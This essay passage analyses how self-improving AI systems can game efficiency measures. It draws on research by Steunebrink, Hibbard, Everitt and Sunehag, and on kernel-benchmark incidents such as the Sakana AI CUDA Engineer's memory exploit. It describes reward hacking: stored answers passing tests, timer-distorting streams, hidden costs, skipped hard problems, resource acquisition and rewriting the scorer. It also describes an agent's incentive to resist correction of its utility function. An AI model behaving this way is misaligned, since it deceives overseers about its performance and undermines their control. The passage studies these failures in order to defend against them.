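Lu tested the difference with learners that had to identify a hidden yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher questions. In the larger version, every learner asked exactly 12 questions and ended with no errors, but they differed in how soon they became certain about the most common inputs. After the common inputs changed, a learner that revised its way of choosing questions was certain of 50% of inputs on average during learning, compared with 9% for one that kept its old way and 45% for one that restarted its search each time. Revision therefore made learning more efficient without changing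 the final result. But a simple method that chose the most useful question for the current sample did even better and used less computation.

In practice, a system may reach other limits long before this one. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let a language model rewrite the software around it and the strategy for rewriting that software, while the model itself stayed fixed. Scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four text-based games, but didn't rise on the hardest game, NetHack. According to Zhou, this was because the fixed model wasn't capable enough to play NetHack and the game gave too little feedback to show which rewrites were worth keeping.

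## What goes wrong when a system maximises the measure

A planner that chooses its successors by an efficiency score will keep any change that raises the score, including changes that are useless to the company. The amount of harm depends partly on whether efficiency is the planner's goal or only a means to another goal.

### Should efficiency be a goal?

*Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, 2013) proposes giving machines a built-in drive to use resources better. The paper treats energy, time and input (the observations a machine takes in) as the basic resources. A user can set a limit on each resource for each goal, and the machine fails as soon as it exceeds a limit. Steunebrink and colleagues want the machine to keep reducing its use even within these limits, because whatever it saves on one task is available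 for others.

A machine can become more efficient by finding a better sequence of actions or by carrying out the same sequence faster. People do the second when they practise. Someone who has just learned to tie shoelaces might take ten seconds, and later three, without learning any new steps. A machine can compile a routine, which means translating it into lower-level code that does the same thing faster. Compiling takes time and makes the routine harder to inspect, so the machine should compile only routines that have proved reliable, preferably when it has no other work.

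If Omohundro is right, a designer doesn't need to add a drive for efficiency, because a system with almost any goal will try to become more efficient to achieve more of it. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that such behaviours are actions a system takes to serve its goals, rather than drives or goals themselves. The commenter mentioned earlier also pointed out that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals.

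A separate reward for efficiency can therefore do harm. Suppose the parcel company awards one point per kilometre saved, plus 20 points for every tenfold reduction in computing time below an hour. Running the exhaustive planner overnight earns 180 points. Running the swapping planner for one minute earns 150 points for kilometres and about 36 for speed, for a total of about 186. A system maximising this reward would choose the swapping planner and give up 30 kilometres a night to save time on a computer that would otherwise be idle.

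There is still a good argument for a built-in drive. A limited machine can't work out the future benefit of every possible speed-up, and Steunebrink and colleagues note that even finding and scheduling routines to compile takes time. Compiling reliable routines during idle hours may be a good rule of thumb, and a bounded-optimal program could well include that rule, but the rule should give way whenever it conflicts with the machine's actual task.

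Steunebrink and colleagues' formula for curiosity, the drive to learn, rewards progress, so the machine earns more the faster it shortens its description of what it has observed. If a designer rewarded every fall in energy use in the same way and ignored every rise, the machine could let a routine become wasteful, repair it, and collect the reward again.

### Passing the test without meeting the goal

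The company can't check a new planner on every possible set of addresses, so it uses a proxy test, a checkable stand-in for the real goal. Suppose the test compares the planner's answers with the best routes for ten known sets of addresses. Sunehag calls a test complete if every output that meets the goal passes, and sound if every output that passes meets the goal. This test is complete because a planner that always finds the best route passes, but it isn't sound, because a program that stores the ten answers and prints nonsense for every other set also passes.

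A system that minimises work looks for the cheapest way to pass. According to Sunehag, every cheapest pass fails the goal exactly when:

least work to pass the test < least work to pass the test and meet the goal

Suppose the table of stored answers takes 10 units of work to produce and a correct planner takes 100. If the table takes the least work of all the ways to pass, the system will produce the table, because the extra 90 units needed for a correct planner count as waste under the measure. A weak search might miss the table and produce a correct planner by luck, but a thorough search will find the table, so the problem gets worse as the system gets better at optimising.

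Adding tests can reverse the inequality. If each stored answer takes one unit, a table for 101 tests takes 101 units, and the correct planner takes fewer. But a planner that works only on the kinds of round in the test may take fewer still, such as 60 units.

The company could switch to a sound test by requiring a proof that the planner is correct. This test would reject every wrong planner, but also any correct planner that lacks a proof. If building a correct planner with a proof takes 400 units, a company that has only 200 can build a correct planner but not one that passes the test.

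The pass rate can also rise while the true success rate falls. Sunehag shows that the pass rate exceeds the true success rate by the rate of false passes minus the rate of false failures. Suppose false passes account for 5 percentage points of the present system's 50% pass rate and 25 percentage points of its successor's 60% pass rate. If there are no false failures, true success has fallen from 45% to 35%. The company can detect this by taking a sample of the programs that passed and trying them on new addresses.

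### A corrected record in code optimisation

The AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the company Sakana AI, uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on Nvidia's graphics chips. In February 2025, the company reported that the system had improved 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times over the standard versions. It also reported speed-ups of up to 381 times for certain operations.

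Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases.

*Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying exactly what a kernel must do, gives corrected figures from a follow-up by Lange and colleagues. The overall speed-up was 3.13 times across all 200 tasks and 1.49 times without the contaminated ones. Some kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast, but they had skipped redundant operations in the tasks, returned fixed outputs for particular inputs, or relied on assumptions about a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

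A flaw in KernelBench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, shows how a memory exploit can work. The evaluation program ran the standard version first, then the new kernel, then compared their outputs. The new kernel could receive the block of memory that still held the standard version's answer, so a kernel that calculated only part of it could pass. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that even kernels that did nothing could pass this way. *Kevin* (2025), which presents another kernel-writing model, describes fixing the flaw by running the new kernel first.

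An average far above the median is one warning of such errors. If nine kernels are 1.5 times as fast and the tenth appears to be 100 times as fast, the average is 11.35 but the median is still 1.5. Another warning is a recorded time too short for the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices normally takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second. A kernel with a recorded time below 0.138 milliseconds has almost certainly skipped or hidden some of the work. This check catches only the most extreme errors, because a slow kernel with a false tenfold speed-up may still have a recorded time above that minimum.

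### Moving costs out of sight

A system can also lower its measured resource use while its actual use stays the same or rises. In the earlier example of a planner that sends calculations to an outside service, suppose a successor cuts the planner's own computing from 100 units per round to 20, while the service uses 120. If the company counts only the planner's own computing, the successor appears five times as efficient, although total computing has risen from 100 units to 140.

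Training can teach a system to inflate its measured speed without anyone intending it. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a kernel-writing system that learned to create extra streams, which are separate queues of work on the chip. The extra streams distorted the timing and produced an apparent 18-fold speed-up, although the calculation ran no faster.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for exploits. A hundred put work on streams that the timer didn't record. Another 67 stored the right output during the correctness check and returned it again during the timed run. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was to calculate with less precise numbers and convert the result back at the end. Those kernels did run faster, but they lost some accuracy, too little for the check to detect.

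Using more of one resource to save another can be sensible. AERA, a system that Steunebrink and colleagues helped to build, compiles its reliable routines and moves the originals from working memory to disk, which saves time and working memory but uses more disk space. They count this as an improvement because they value time above working memory and working memory above disk space. Others can dispute that judgement. A measure that leaves out a resource gives it zero weight without anyone having judged what it is worth.

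The company can find hidden costs by comparing the planner's figures with records the planner doesn't control, such as the electricity bill or the supplier's invoice. Steunebrink and colleagues insist that designers measure time with an external clock rather than by counting processor cycles. *CANN Bench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, gives credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the chip.

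### Choosing easy problems

Suppose a planner receives ten problems. Eight take 1 unit of computing each and two take 46 each, so it solves all ten with 100 units, or 0.1 problems per unit. If its successor skips the two hard problems, it solves eight with 8 units, or 1 problem per unit. Measured efficiency rises tenfold, although the successor is no better at any of the problems.

In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) address this difficulty for AI systems that choose their own research questions. They define efficiency as validated progress in knowledge divided by total cost, and warn that a system can keep its costs low by picking trivial questions or abandoning hard investigations. They therefore report each kind of cost separately and judge efficiency only together with the validity and scientific value of the results. The parcel company would only need to choose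 the problems itself and count every refusal as a failure.

A self-modifying system may also control the program that generates its test problems. Yang and colleagues point out that such a program can silently drop difficult cases, so that scores rise while the system's ability narrows. The company can check for this by running an old, unchanged version of the system on the new problems. If the old version also scores higher than it did before, the problems have become easier.

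Some problems are easy by accident. When METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, re-examined KernelBench, it filtered out 43 tasks, some of which had the same answer for every input. One task was to compute the average output of softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1, so the average depends only on the number of outputs. A kernel that returns this constant is correct and extremely fast, but its speed is not evidence of skill at writing kernels. The Scaling Intelligence Lab kept such tasks where they matched real uses and repaired or replaced others.

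### Taking more resources

A score based on total performance rewards a system for acquiring resources. If the score measures only kilometres saved, running the swapping planner for an hour instead of a minute counts as an improvement, even though it uses sixty times as much computing to save another 20 kilometres. Taking over every other computer in the depot would also count as an improvement if it saved one more kilometre.

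Hibbard argues that, in general, an agent with limited computing can only approximate the best action. More computing would make its approximations more accurate, which would raise its expected utility. An agent that takes its limits into account will therefore choose actions that increase its resources.

Such an agent can't directly calculate the benefit of extra resources, because it would need those resources to work out what it would do with them. Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn a model of itself from its past actions and the value that followed each one. It can then estimate the value of adding resources without simulating the result. Similarly, a designer can use the relation between search depth and playing strength to predict how strong an improved chess program will be before building it.

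Hibbard also ran a small experiment on competition for resources. Two programs repeatedly chose heads or tails. One won if the choices matched, and the other won if they differed. Each program used a table of its opponent's past behaviour to predict the next choice. The tables started at the same length, grew after wins, and shrank after losses. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually held all the table space and the other could never recover. Adding more random choices made the contest stable, since no table can predict a random choice. Because the rules gave resources to the winner, the experiment shows how an advantage can compound, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

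The company can distinguish gains from better planning from gains from more computing by testing each successor at the old computing budget. Charging the planner for computing would also discourage it from taking more, but only if the charge covered everything it used.

### Rewriting the scorer

The most direct way to raise a score is to change the program that calculates it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether an agent would want to do this depends on how it values the future. In the paper's model, an agent chooses at each step both an action and its utility function for the next step. The paper assumes that the agent can make any such change at any time.

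They give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. There are three ways it could value this option:

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and assumes that it will go on acting as its present program would.
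- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what its changed program would actually do.

Suppose the agent now scores an average of 0.6 per step. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would average 0.1 by the original function. If each later step counts for 90% as much as the one before, a steady score is worth ten times its value per step:

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Result |
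|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a hedonistic agent, setting the utility function to 1 forever is at least as good as anything else it could do. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and keep its score, and is hard to stop. The ignorant agent might damage itself by accident because it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

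A realistic agent that starts with an optimal program will switch only to programs that perform equally well by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. It can still become more efficient by switching to a faster version of itself that behaves in essentially the same way.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent won't choose to change its utility function, assuming that it discounts the future at a constant rate, its environment can't read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The third assumption is important because it makes the agent keep its present program whenever there is a tie, so even an ignorant agent would leave itself alone. Everitt and colleagues' result for realistic agents holds regardless of how the agent breaks ties, and agrees with Schmidhuber's conclusion that a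 Gödel machine would rewrite its utility function only if the present function favoured the change.

These theorems offer less assurance about a real system. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification would do. In the later version of his proof, Hibbard also assumes that the agent has enough resources for all the calculations, which a system with a budget does not have.

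The same three choices arise when a company tests a successor. If the successor's own scoring code grades it, the comparison is hedonistic. If the old scoring code grades records of the old version's behaviour, the comparison is ignorant, because it leaves out whatever has changed. The company should use the old scoring code to grade the successor's behaviour.

#### False inputs and resistance to correction

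Protecting the scorer doesn't protect the information it receives. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, an agent earns a point each time it correctly predicts a true-or-false value. It can be certain of the value on three steps out of four and must guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. The agent could overwrite its own observations, but it would then lose track of the real value and average only 0.5, so it leaves them alone. Hibbard demonstrates this only in two small examples. The method also requires the designer to specify what the agent should look for in a model it hasn't yet learned.

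A realistic agent also has a reason to protect a bad utility function. Suppose the company discovers that its efficiency score leaves out electricity and decides to add it. The correction would make future versions worse by the present score, so the planner has a reason to resist it. Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent may, for the same reason, remove its own tendency to explore if exploration lowers its expected utility.

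### What the remedies leave unsolved

Keeping the evaluator outside the system's control stops the system from rewriting its score and gives every version the same scale. Yang and colleagues would also separate audit records, permissions and the means of undoing a change from ordinary self-modification. A fixed evaluator can remain difficult as systems improve: Sunehag proves that a single evaluator, fixed in advance, can have levels that demand ever more work from every system in a large family. But a demanding test can still measure the wrong thing, and every successor can exploit a flaw in a fixed evaluator. After the Scaling Intelligence Lab patched known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect. The lab recommends that people carefully inspect any high-scoring output. After each repair to the evaluator, someone also has to rescore the older versions to keep the scores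 comparable.

A system can't score well on fresh tasks by storing answers, provided that someone else chooses the tasks after the system is finished. Fresh tasks are less reliable for catching rare errors. A planner that gives a wrong answer on 1% of rounds has a 37% chance of passing 100 fresh tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. Fresh tasks also don't help when the flaw is in the scoring. For example, a kernel that distorts the timer will distort it on new tasks too.

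A hard budget removes the reward for using more of a resource than the limit allows, because better quality can't make up for exceeding it. But a budget restricts only the resources it covers, and a tight limit on one increases the incentive to use others. If the limit applies only during tests, the system can use unlimited computing to prepare for them. A budget also gives the system no reason to use less than the limit.

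Quality thresholds rule out poor work that can score well on a ratio because it uses few resources. But a system that minimises resource use will do just enough to pass, as the kernels with less precise numbers did. The threshold also has to suit the task. METR removed some KernelBench tasks because their outputs were so small that they fell within the benchmark's noise level of 0.01. On such a task, a kernel that always output zero might pass. A much stricter check could reject correct kernels because of harmless rounding differences.

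In general, it is best to give the system a separate goal and treat efficiency as a constraint. The company could tell its planner to save as many kilometres as possible within fixed limits on time, electricity and outside help, and to compare resource use only when two successors save the same distance. The planner would then keep using the exhaustive search overnight. It would accept a successor that found the same 180-kilometre saving in 40 minutes, but never one that saved less distance in exchange for a better efficiency score.

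This arrangement has a drawback, because the planner would use its whole hour even to save one more metre. The company can prevent that by penalising computing, but then it has to choose the size of the penalty. The planner would also still benefit from looser limits, so the company has to enforce them from outside the planner. And if the company forgets to require a visit to every address, the planner can save many kilometres by skipping the most distant customers, however little computing it uses.
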